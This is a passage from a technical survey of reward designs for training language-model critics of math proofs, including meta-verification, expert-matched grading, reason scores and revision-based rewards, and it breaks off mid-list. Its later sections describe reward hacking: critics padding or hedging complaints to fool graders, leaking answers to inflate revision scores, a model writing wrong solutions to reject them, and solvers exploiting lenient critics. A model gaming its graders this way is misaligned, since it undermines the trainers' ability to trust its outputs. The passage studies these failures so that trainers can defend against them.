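In this last stage, the model also trained on the expert-graded critiques, so the finished critic can grade critiques too.

The grading instructions focus on the errors a critique reports. A critique gets 0 if all of these errors are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all valid, or the critique reports none, it gets 1. That grade drops to 0.5 if the critique misstates something or its score doesn't fit the errors it found. The grade therefore depends on whether the critique supports the verdict as well as whether it is true. The grader ignores praise, so wrongly calling a step valid doesn't lower the grade.

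Suppose that an expert scored the cosine solution 0. The rewards would be:

| Critique | Critic's score | Score reward | Grade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the real error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A with an added false complaint about step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: the false complaint only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original reward is 1 for each of the first three critiques. The product gives them different rewards, even late in training, when every critique of a solution may have the right score.

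### How much meta-verification improved the critiques

On proofs held out from training, the average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before, so tracking score accuracy alone would have missed the increase.

The gain is hard to interpret because the grader that helped train the critic also measured its improvement. The critic's critiques may have become more truthful, or it may have learned which false complaints the grader accepts. Shao and colleagues don't report having experts grade critiques from before and after training.

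The average also includes critiques that report no errors, which nearly always get full marks. If these made up 30% of the total, the average grade of the others would have risen from 0.79 to 0.94. A critic could also raise its average by reporting fewer errors. The unchanged score accuracy makes it unlikely that the critic stopped reporting errors altogether, but it could have kept its safest objection to each flawed proof and dropped the rest. That would be acceptable for a critic that only has to find one fatal error, but it would make the critic less useful to an author trying to repair a proof.

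Giving full marks for reporting nothing can also make a weak critic lenient, as the exact-match reward does. In a simplified version with two verdicts, the threshold formula is the same, except that the average grade for rejecting a flawed solution replaces the location score. At an average grade of 0.85, the threshold is 46%, close to neutral, but it falls as the grade falls. Meta-verification therefore suits a critic whose complaints are already mostly valid.

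Shao and colleagues also use grading to label new proofs. They sample many critiques of each proof. For each critique that reports errors, they run the grader several times, and the critique counts as valid if most of the runs confirm it. A proof's label is the lowest score that any critique gave it, provided enough valid critiques gave that score. If no critique contains a confirmed error, the label is 1. They discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

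Sampling many critiques helps because a critic needs to find a subtle error only once. If it finds the error in 20% of its critiques, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 independent critiques identifies it. Sampling also produces more invented errors, so the grader is needed to filter them out. This procedure replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

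### Grading critiques against an expert's analysis

Kong and colleagues make grading easier by giving the grader an expert's analysis of the same proof. Their benchmark has 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training marked the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it, and gave their reasons.

They mark both kinds of error because the first error in a proof is often trivial. In one example, a solver has to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. In step 5, the solver mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. The fatal error is in step 9, where the solver treats the circle as the minimum because it is the only stationary curve, without proving that a minimum exists. A reward for finding the first wrong step would train the critic to flag step 5 instead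 of step 9.

The grader, gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with the expert's analysis and chooses one of four levels:

| Level | What the critique does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | right verdict, with every relevant error and no significant false complaint | 1 |
| Basic match | finds the fatal error but misses a smaller one or adds a minor false complaint | 0.75 |
| Poor match | rejects the proof but misses the fatal error or makes serious false complaints | 0.5 |
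| Wrong verdict | accepts a flawed proof or rejects a sound one | 0 |

For the circle proof, reporting only step 9 would earn 0.75, and reporting only the sign convention would earn 0.5. The reward measures truth by agreement with an expert. The grader is instructed not to judge the proof itself, so a real error that the expert missed counts as false.

The expert's analysis helps the grader a great deal. Without it, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs it judged, but when it graded critiques using the analysis, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. A grader without such help, like the one Shao and colleagues trained, has a much harder task and needs more scrutiny.

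Kong and colleagues also used the four levels to test existing models. The last column of this table gives the average credit on invalid proofs when credit depends on the reasons as well as the verdict.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Credit on invalid proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
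| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.75 per correct rejection. A correct rejection with poor reasons still earns 0.5, so this average would fit a mixture in which half of the critiques matched the expert exactly and half gave poor reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs but averaged 0.92 per correct rejection, a difference that verdict accuracy alone would not show.

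### What grading the reasons added to training

Kong and colleagues trained a critic with GRPO, starting from the 35-billion-parameter model Intern-S2-Preview. Their ablation comes closest to a direct test of this kind of reward on a math critic, because one run rewarded only the verdict and another used the four-level reward. Each later row adds one more change.

| Version | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Harmonic mean |
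|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Four-level reward | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| + more expert-labeled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| + repaired proofs as sound examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| + acceptance only if eight critiques all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Grading the reasons raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 percentage points without lowering the acceptance rate for valid ones. The direction is encouraging, but the test set has only 94 proofs. If half of them are invalid, 4.8 points is about two proofs.

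The ablation's figures all concern verdicts. The four-level reward is higher for better reasons, but Kong and colleagues don't report whether the trained critic's reasons improved. Grading the critiques from the two runs on the same 94 proofs would be an easy way to find out.

The mix of sound and flawed proofs in the training data mattered more than the reward. Most of the proofs chosen for expert labeling were flawed, and adding more of them made the critic too strict. The team then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions, checked the repairs with two strong models, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as sound examples. This raised the harmonic mean by 12.7 points, compared with 2.6 for grading the reasons, so a trainer with a limited budget would do better to balance the labels first.

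Rewarding critiques that give poor reasons may have limited the effect of the grading. Critiques A, B and C of the cosine solution would earn 1, 0.5 and 0, the same as under an equally weighted sum of process and outcome labels. These rewards do not discourage B's false complaint.

An objection can also be true without justifying the verdict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. When the omission is real, a grader that checks only whether the reported defect exists would approve the critique, so its instructions should also cover whether the defect justifies the verdict.

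### Learning from a critic that has seen the solution

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) found little benefit from grading critiques in an experiment that used Qwen3-8B as both solver and critic. The critic gave a verdict and written feedback, and the solver revised the solution until the critic accepted it or 20 rounds had passed. Training the critic on verdicts alone improved the solver's final accuracy only marginally, and adding a grade for the feedback had little effect.

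This is weak evidence against meta-verification. Wu and Raghunathan had no access to the grader from *DeepSeekMath-V2*, so they used GPT-5.2 without training it on expert grades. They also measured whether the solver reached the right answer, and an 8-billion-parameter model can't always solve a hard problem even with true feedback. Still, the result suggests that prompting a strong model to grade critiques may not be enough.

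Their own method, self-trained verification, replaces the grader with a better-informed copy of the critic. The copy, called the teacher, has the reference solution in its prompt. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The critic writes a critique without seeing the reference.
2. At each token of that critique, the teacher computes how probable it finds each possible next token.
3. Training moves the critic's probabilities towards the teacher's.
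4. A separate outcome reward for the verdict is added with a fixed weight.

A teacher given a derivation that uses cos(360° − θ) can detect that step 2 of the cosine solution departs from it. If the critic starts to write that step 2 is valid, the teacher will give those words a low probability. The critic gets a correction at every token instead of one numerical grade for the whole critique.

On problems the solver rarely got right by itself, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained critic and 27.4% with the trained one. At the same acceptance rate, the solutions the trained critic accepted were three to five times as likely to be right. Fine-tuning the critic on the teacher's critiques gave no improvement. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a critic trained only on the teacher's text performs poorly once its own wording departs from the teacher's.

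They also measured the value of the feedback separately by replacing every verdict with the true one, so that only the feedback differed. Feedback from the untrained critic raised the solver's accuracy by 5.2 points compared with just telling the solver that the solution seemed wrong, and feedback from the trained critic added another 3.2 points. So training improved the content of the critiques as well as the verdicts.

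It is less certain that the critiques became more accurate, because useful feedback can contain false statements and nobody graded the feedback for truth. The teacher may also mistake a difference from the reference for an error. This is most likely with proofs, where a valid argument can look nothing like the reference. The next section covers a separate approach, which rewards a critique directly for the correction it produces.

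### Matching the reasons that people give

The third kind of reward compares the critic's reasons with those of human judges. The main study concerns general preferences, so its evidence for math critics is indirect. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to choose the better of two responses to requests about coding, science and everyday subjects, in several languages. Human annotators had compared the same pairs of responses and explained their choices.

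One of their examples shows that models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A user wants advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Annotators preferred response B because response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 checked the lengths, noticed the missing name and matched three of the four human reasons. The smaller o3-mini matched none, instead praising B's emoji and its heading about using fewer than 100 characters.

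To turn this into a reward, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate reasons. The model in training lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another language model pairs them with the human ones, using each reason at most once. The reason score is the average precision:

reason score = (sum of the precision at each matched position) / (number of human reasons).

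Suppose there are four human reasons, and the model's first and third reasons each match a different one. The precision is 1 at the first place and 2/3 at the third, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the model's fourth and fifth reasons were the matches instead, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. The reward is the reason score multiplied by the outcome reward.

This table shows how many of the human reasons the models recovered when they could list only a fixed number:

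| Training | General requests (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Reason score × outcome reward | 37.2 | 25.3 |

The often-quoted rise from 25% to 37% compares the trained model with its starting point. Outcome training lowered the figure to 21%, so the difference between the two methods is 16 points. On creative writing, which was not in the training data and had different annotators, the method mostly prevented a decline. These tests used a different model for matching than the one that supplied the reward, which makes them more convincing than tests using the training grader.

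During training, the two models earned almost the same outcome reward, but the quality of their reasons diverged. Under outcome reward alone, reasons became vaguer. The model wrote that code had a logical error without locating it, or that one response was more detailed. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, such reasons almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking adds little to an outcome reward, so the model replaces it with cues that take less work. A math critic could degrade in the same way, from identifying the missing minus sign to saying that the trigonometry in step 2 is doubtful.

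Training the models to give better reasons also improved their choices overall, but less reliably in math. On the math part of JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% with the combined reward and 78.6% with outcome reward alone. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 82.1% with either reward. On the math part of RM-Bench, the combined reward raised the smaller model's score by 3.1 points and lowered the larger model's by 0.4.

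Matching also suits mathematics less well in principle. People's reasons largely define what a good judgment of an advertisement is, but a mathematical objection can be valid even if no expert thought of it. Critique G would score nothing if the expert had listed only the missing minus sign. A trainer who uses expert reasons should therefore use them to confirm errors, and have someone review plausible objections that match none of them.

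### Needing fewer human explanations

The Qwen method needs a human explanation for every training example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reduce this requirement, again for general preferences. They had human explanations for 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples and only the preferred response for the rest. From the explanations, they trained one model to write a list of key points that a good critique should cover, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique. With m, u and e as the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the reason score is

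q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

An expert's key points for the cosine solution might be that step 2 drops a minus sign and that the correct formula gives 152. A critique that covers both gets a score q of 1. If it covers the first but omits the second, q is 0.67, and if it misstates the second, q is 0.5. The critique's reward is 1 plus a fixed multiple of q if its verdict is right, and 0 if its verdict is wrong.

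Removing the reason score from the training of a 12-billion-parameter model raised the share of its right choices that had unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. A critique counted as unreliable if GPT-5.5 judged that its main argument agreed poorly with the human one. Accuracy also fell on six of the seven benchmarks, mostly by only a few points. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, this is stronger evidence of the score's effect than a before-and-after comparison.

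Li and colleagues also tested RC-GRPO, which appears to be the Qwen team's reward, and found no overall gain over plain GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, both averaged 65.9% accuracy. With the larger model, RC-GRPO averaged 66.6% and plain GRPO 67.4%. But RC-GRPO could learn only from the 12,000 examples with human explanations, while plain GRPO used all 60,000. Trainers may face the same choice in practice, between a better reward on a few examples and a simpler one on many.

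For mathematics, the same approach would mean collecting expert analyses of a few thousand solutions and training a model to predict the key points of other solutions. These predictions would be less reliable than those for preferences, because predicting the key point of a flawed proof requires finding the flaw. With preferences, a model that has learned what annotators value can guess what they would notice in a new response.

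### How a critic can exploit the grader

A grader is itself a language model, and reinforcement learning will train the critic to exploit any of the grader's weaknesses that raise the reward. In the clearest documented case, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, and the model's choices stopped agreeing with its own arguments because the reward didn't depend on the choice. A grade for the critique should therefore be used only in addition to the outcome reward.

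A critic can pad its critique without lowering a score based on matching. The EnGRICH formula counts only the listed key points, so critique A could add its false complaint about step 1 and lose nothing. Average precision likewise doesn't fall when extra reasons come after the last match, and Wang and colleagues did not limit the number of reasons during training. A math critic trained on either score could learn to list every objection it can generate. Meta-verification would prevent this because it lowers the grade for any error the critique reports without grounds, but it doesn't penalize omissions.

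Vague complaints are another risk with any grader. "Step 2 needs more justification" is hard to refute, and a cautious grader may accept it whether the step is right or wrong. Requiring the critic to quote the faulty claim and state what is wrong with it gives the grader something specific to check.

The trainer can test whether the grader accepts false critiques by pairing a valid critique of a flawed solution with a corrected version of that solution. For the cosine problem, critique A would accompany a solution whose step 2 uses cos(360° − θ), which makes the complaint about a missing minus sign false. A grader that still approves the critique is probably responding to its wording. A hundred such pairs, mixed with the original ones, would show how often the grader accepts false complaints and how often it rejects true ones.

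This test has to be repeated with critiques from later in training, because by then the critic has adapted to the grader. People should also read and score about a hundred of the critic's rejections at the start of training and again at the end. If the grader's average score rises and theirs doesn't, the critic has learned to get higher scores from the grader without writing better critiques.

### The cost of grading

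Comparing step numbers takes almost no compute, while a grader has to process every critique it scores. Kong and colleagues sampled 16 critiques per proof and graded them with a 120-billion-parameter model, more than three times the size of the critic. Li and colleagues report that their method takes noticeably longer to train than plain GRPO, an increase comparable to that of other methods that score reasons. The finished critic runs without the grader, so the extra compute is needed only during training.

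The trainer can avoid some grader calls by first running the checks that need little compute. If a wrong verdict makes the reward 0, as it does when the reward is a product that includes the verdict score, the grader can skip every critique with a wrong verdict. For a critic that is right 70% of the time, this avoids 30% of the calls. If the product also includes a score for locating the error, the grader can skip critiques that name the wrong step too. It then has to judge only the explanation of an error whose location the label confirms.

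Expert time is usually the larger expense. Kong and colleagues needed about 2,000 expert analyses, and Shao and colleagues needed expert scores for proofs and separate grades for critiques. Grading a critique takes less work than finding the errors in a proof, because the critique shows where to look. But grades for an early critic's critiques cover the mistakes that critic made, and a later critic may make different ones. A label for the first wrong step in a solution stays valid however the critic changes.

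## Rewarding critiques by the corrections they lead to

A trainer can also test a critique by having the solver use it to revise its solution, then checking the revision against the answer key. A program can do this check, and the method needs no step labels or expert explanations. However, the result depends on the solver as well as the critique.

### How the reward works

The procedure has four steps:

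1. The solver writes a solution, and the answer key shows whether it is right.
2. The critic writes a critique and gives a verdict.
3. The solver gets the problem, its own solution and the critique, and writes several revisions.
4. The critique's revision score is the share of these revisions that reach the right answer.

For the cosine solution that ends in 28, critique A points out the missing minus sign in step 2. The solver can then switch to cos θ = cos(360° − θ) and get 152. Critique B incorrectly identifies the subtraction in step 1 as the error. The solver checks it, gets 208° again and has no new reason to doubt the false formula in step 2. Some revisions will still be right, because the solver may notice the real error while rewriting. If 6 of 8 revisions are right after critique A and 2 of 8 after critique B, the revision scores are 0.75 and 0.25.

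With an outcome reward of 1 for the right verdict, A earns 1.75 and B earns 1.25. If the group also contains critique C, which accepts the solution and earns 0, the advantages are +0.75, +0.25 and −1. Training still reinforces B's false complaint, though only a third as strongly as A's true one. Once critiques like C are gone, the remaining critiques all earn the same outcome reward, so only the revision score separates them. A's advantage is then +0.25 and B's is −0.25, so training starts to discourage invented errors.

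### RefCritic: the verdict first, then corrections

In *RefCritic*, Tang and colleagues use this kind of sum:

r = verdict reward + λ × revision score.

The revision score counts only when the solution is wrong and the critic rejects it.

The team first fine-tuned critics on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger model, all of which reached the correct verdict. On solutions to AIME 2025 problems, this raised the verdict accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%, compared with 14.4% without any critique. Many of the critiques reached the correct verdict through poor reasoning or gave only vague advice.

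The team then trained the critic with GRPO for 600 steps, rewarding only the verdict (λ = 0), and for 300 more with λ = 1 and eight revisions per critique. An ablation on the Qwen critic included a control that kept λ at 0 throughout. The table shows the solver's accuracy after one round of critique and revision.

| Training | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
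| Verdict reward, one stage | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, both stages | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

With the same amount of training, adding the revision score gained 1.3 to 2.1 points over the verdict reward alone. Most of the gain over fine-tuning came from the verdict reward. Better verdicts can raise these figures even if the advice stays the same, because the solver revises only the solutions the critic rejects. When the critic and solver both came from the stronger R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the last stage raised accuracy from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered it on the other two sets.

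On ProcessBench, the Qwen critic reached an F1 of 68.0, up from 49.7 for the untrained model, and the R1 critic reached 77.1, up from 68.8. Neither was trained on step labels. Their critiques don't number the steps, so another model identified the step each critique marked as wrong. Both critics beat *DeepCritic*, which scored 65.6 in the same tests despite training on step labels, but they are twice its size.

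The team gives no ProcessBench score for a critic trained on the verdict alone, so it is unknown how much the revision score helps the critic locate errors. It may help only a little, since Fan and colleagues' best critic scored higher without revisions, though that critic started from a newer model.

### Why rewarding only corrections distorts the verdict

If the aim is a better solution, the verdict reward may seem unnecessary. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried dropping it, with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. They tested three rewards:

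- Final: 1 if the revision is right, otherwise 0.
- Change: the final reward, minus 1 if the original solution was right.
- Correction: 1 for turning a wrong solution into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right one right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too lenient. It encouraged the solver to keep its answers, which protected right solutions but led to few corrections of wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic too harsh, which led to more corrections but put more right solutions at risk. Under each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts got better on either the right or the wrong solutions and worse on the others.

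A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the solver leaves accepted solutions alone, and after a rejection it repairs 15% of wrong solutions and keeps 70% of right ones right. Let p be the critic's estimate of the chance that the solution is right. Under the final reward, accepting earns p and rejecting earns 0.7p + 0.15(1 − p), so accepting earns more when p is above 33%. Under the correction reward, accepting earns 0.2p and rejecting earns 0.14p + 0.15(1 − p), so accepting earns more only when p is above 71%.

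With this solver, the lenient critic maximizes final accuracy because revision is risky. But its verdicts would mislead anyone using them to judge solutions, and a better solver would need a different threshold. This risk is common. In *RealCritic*, Tang and colleagues had models critique and correct their own solutions. Most gained less than 5% from repairing wrong solutions and often lost more than 10% by spoiling right ones.

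### How Critique-RL protects the verdict

Xi and colleagues' solution is to train in two stages. The first uses only the outcome reward for the verdict. In the second, the reward is

r = final reward + β × verdict reward.

The second stage also penalizes the critic for moving too far from the first stage's model. The solver writes one revision per critique. The paper gives two values for β, 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so anyone reproducing the method should try both.

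The ablation used Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Each cell lists the solver's accuracy after revision, then the critic's verdict accuracy.

| Training | MATH (%) | AQuA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 44.2 / 66.5 | 46.5 / 62.0 |
| First stage only | 45.9 / 78.7 | 54.7 / 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 / 79.7 | 53.9 / 66.5 |
| Both, second stage without verdict protection | 47.3 / 77.7 | 53.5 / 61.6 |
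| Full method | 48.6 / 82.8 | 56.7 / 69.9 |

Without the verdict reward and the penalty in the second stage, verdict accuracy was 5 points lower on MATH and 8 points lower on AQuA. The evidence for having two stages is weaker, because the full method trains for 500 steps per stage and the single-stage versions may have had less training. More training does help, since repeating both stages raised accuracy after revision on MATH to 51.0%.

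Critiques that lead to successful repairs also appear to be mostly good. Xi and colleagues sampled 600 such critiques and had GPT-4o grade them with access to the reference solutions. It rated 93.3% as high quality, a much larger share than people found among critiques with correct verdicts in the *RealCritic* study, although the two studies used different graders and critics. Xi and colleagues didn't grade critiques that failed to produce a repair, so it is unclear how many good ones the reward missed.

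Rewarding only corrections can work if the critic already gives good verdicts. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic of computer programs this way. They first fine-tuned it on critiques written by another copy of the model, which was given the results of running the program. This raised the critic's verdict F1 from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning then barely changed that score (69.1), but it cut the share of programs that went from right to wrong when revised from 3.0% to 0.9%, and raised the share that went from wrong to right from 3.5% to 4.7%.

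*Critique-RL*'s verdict reward still does not depend on which step the critic blames. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) adapts the two stages to critics of generated web pages, but its first reward depends on whether the critic correctly identifies which requirements the page meets. A trainer with step labels could do the equivalent for a math critic by replacing the verdict reward with a reward for locating the first wrong step.

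### Using revisions to reduce reward noise

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes right verdicts reached through wrong critiques as noise in the outcome reward. In its method, a model samples several solutions to one problem, then several critiques of one solution, which is the "second-order rollout" in the title. The same model writes the solutions and critiques and learns from both.

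To reduce the noise, they add a revision score to the usual 0.7 for a correct verdict. A critique that rejects the solution earns up to 0.7 more, in proportion to the share of correct revisions, and one that accepts it earns up to 0.1 more. With 6 of 8 revisions correct, critique A would earn 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 1.225, while critique B, with 2 of 8, would earn 0.875. In the experiments, the model wrote only one revision per critique to save compute, so the share was always 0 or 1.

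Without the revision score, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 84.6% of solutions to MATH-500 problems after training on both tasks, and 80.5% after training on critiques alone. Yang and colleagues report that adding the score improved both judging and solving in each case. They show the gains in charts but don't discuss their size. They measured judging by verdict accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the revision score reduced false critiques, the problem they wanted to solve.

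Using one model as both solver and critic created another shortcut. When the model wrote its own solutions but training updated it only on critiques, it learned to write wrong solutions and then reject them all. *RefCritic* and *Critique-RL* avoid this by keeping the solver fixed.

### Critiques that give away the solution

A critic can earn a high revision score by solving the problem and telling the solver the answer. If critique B ended with "the answer should be 152", all eight revisions might be right even though its only complaint about the solution is false.

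*RefCritic* filtered such leaks out of the example critiques and instructed the critic not to solve the problem or reveal any answer. The solver sees only the critic's closing comment, not the long reasoning before it. But the reward doesn't penalize leaks, so reinforcement learning could bring them back. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues describe a safeguard. The risk may be higher in *Critique-RL*, whose solver had learned to follow critiques faithfully.

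Masking the answer only partly prevents a critique from revealing it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the right answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in feedback to a solver. If the answer were 152, this would mask "152" but not "subtract 208 from 360".

A trainer could also penalize leaks directly. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite questions for a solver, applies a penalty when the rewritten question makes the right answer much easier for another model to predict. With a math critic, the trainer would need to set the threshold carefully, since a correct explanation of the error also makes the right answer more predictable.

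Another check is to give the solver the problem and the critique without the original solution. Critique A should then help much less, because it refers to a formula the solver can't see. A critique that helps just as much without the original solution probably contains a solution of its own.

### When the solver matters more than the critique

A strong solver may be able to fix a solution when told only that something is wrong. If it repairs the cosine solution after any rejection, A and B both score 8 out of 8 and GRPO doesn't reinforce one over the other. If the solver repairs 60% of its solutions anyway and a true critique raises this to 85%, there is still a training signal, because only the difference between the two rates matters.

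Neither *RefCritic* nor *Critique-RL* compares its critiques with a plain statement that the solution is wrong. Wu and Raghunathan made this comparison in the experiment described earlier and found that the feedback itself helped. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran a fuller set of controls on writing tasks. The table shows how much different kinds of feedback improved the quality score of a text, which was 72.33 before revision.

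| Feedback | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Trained critic's critique of this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement came from having a second attempt. The rest depended on what the critique said about that particular text, which supports the idea behind revision scores, at least for writing.

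A true critique can also fail because the solver can't use it. Jiang and colleagues gave solvers up to ten attempts, with feedback from a model that had the right answer and, where available, the full solution. On AIME 2024, even the best solvers stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to solvers not following clear and accurate feedback. With such a solver, critique A might also get only 2 of 8, and training would reward it no more than B.

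The revision score therefore favors critiques that suit a particular solver. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different solver, and used each critic's critiques to train Qwen3-8B. The critic that had trained with Qwen3-8B raised that solver's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 for the other two. This specialization is a drawback for a critic that has to judge solutions from many sources, though it is useful if the critic will always work with the same solver.

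Their own reward uses a language model that reads the original text, the critique and the revision, and assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver acted on it and whether that aspect improved. A critic trained with this reward produced the +2.78 in the table, while one rewarded only for better revisions produced +2.11. But this reward again relies on a grader, which revisions were supposed to replace, and meta-verification checks the truth of a critique more directly.

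Before training the critic, a trainer can test whether a solver is suitable by having it revise flawed solutions using a hundred true critiques and a hundred that correctly judge the solution wrong but cite an invented error. If the revisions are right about equally often with both kinds, rewarding the critic for correct revisions will not train it to find real errors.

### Sound solutions have nothing to repair

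Revising a correct solution can only leave it correct or make it worse. *RefCritic* gives no revision score in this case, so only the verdict counts. *Critique-RL* rewards the critic if the solver's revision is still correct. Yang and colleagues give a bonus of 0.1 for this when the critic accepts the solution. But when the critic wrongly rejects it, their formula still gives up to 0.7, only 0.1 less than for a correct verdict. The critic earns the full 0.7 if the solver keeps the right answer despite the false complaint.

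These choices affect how lenient the critic becomes. The next table extends the earlier calculation, with a solver that, after a rejection, repairs 15% of wrong solutions and keeps 70% of right ones. It shows how likely a solution has to be right before accepting it gives the critic a higher expected reward than rejecting it.

| Reward | Threshold for accepting |
|---|---|
| Final reward only | 33% |
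| *Critique-RL*, second stage, β = 0.2 | 41% |
| *Critique-RL*, second stage, β = 0.9 | 47% |
| *RefCritic*, λ = 1 | 53% |
| Correction reward only | 71% |
| Yang and colleagues | 72% |

The thresholds for *RefCritic* and for *Critique-RL* with the larger β are close to the neutral 50%. The *RefCritic* threshold rises as the solver repairs a larger share of wrong solutions, reaching 60% when the solver repairs half of them. None of the papers reports this calculation, and a trainer would need to redo it with the repair rates of the actual solver.

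A harsher option is to penalize the critic when its critique leads the solver to abandon a right answer. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the model that revises, with different rewards for correcting a wrong answer, keeping a right one, changing a right one to a wrong one, and staying wrong.

Revisions also can't reveal an invalid step behind a right answer. In the solution that reaches 152 through a false claim, critique D flags the claim and critique E accepts the solution. The solver may fix the derivation in response to D, but the answer stays 152, so checking it against the answer key shows no improvement. Under the final reward alone, D and E earn the same if the solver keeps its answer. Under *RefCritic* and both stages of *Critique-RL*, E earns more.

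### The cost of revisions

Each training step in *RefCritic* uses 128 solutions with eight critiques each, or 1,024 critiques. With eight revisions per critique, that means up to 8,192 revisions per step and about 2.5 million over the last 300 steps. *RefCritic* therefore trains on the verdict alone for the first 600 steps. The revision score counts only for flawed solutions that the critic rejects, so on a balanced training set, skipping the other revisions cuts the total by at least half.

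Writing fewer revisions per critique also saves compute but makes the score noisier. Suppose the solver's true success rate is 75% after critique A and 25% after critique B. With one revision each, B scores at least as high as A 44% of the time. This falls to 11% with four revisions each and 3% with eight. The score from a single revision is still right on average, so the critic can learn from it, but needs more examples to learn the same difference.

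## What happens when the critic is used to train a solver

A trainer can use a trained critic to reward a solver, either alongside an answer key or on problems that have none. This tests the critic harder than a fixed set of solutions does, because the solver's solutions change during training. If the critic wrongly accepts some kind of flawed solution, GRPO will make the solver produce more of that kind.

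Even a very rare mistake by the critic can become common in the solver's work. Suppose the critic accepts any wrong solution that uses a certain trick, and one in a thousand of the solver's solutions uses it. On a fixed test set, this lowers the critic's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the solver writes 4,000 solutions per training step, about four of them use the trick, and each gets the full reward. If each round of training multiplies the odds of an accepted kind of solution by 1.5, then on problems it can't solve, the solver will use the trick about half the time after 17 rounds and almost always after 34.

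*VeriGate* reports that when a process reward model's score was the solver's only reward, the score rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. One highly scored solution was neatly laid out step by step but contained a fundamental reasoning error.

A stronger grader can prevent such a decline, or at least delay it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training on medical tasks with rewards from a weak grader and from a strong one. With the weak grader, scores on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while with the strong grader they were still improving when training ended.

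### Step labels without an answer key

The most detailed account of a solver exploiting a math critic is *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), which has also appeared under the title *ScalePRM*. The team first trained a critic without human labels or an answer key:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems.
2. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked every solution 16 times, marking each step correct or incorrect.
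3. The majority of the 16 checks decided each step's label.
4. The team picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step and used it as a training example.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 such examples.

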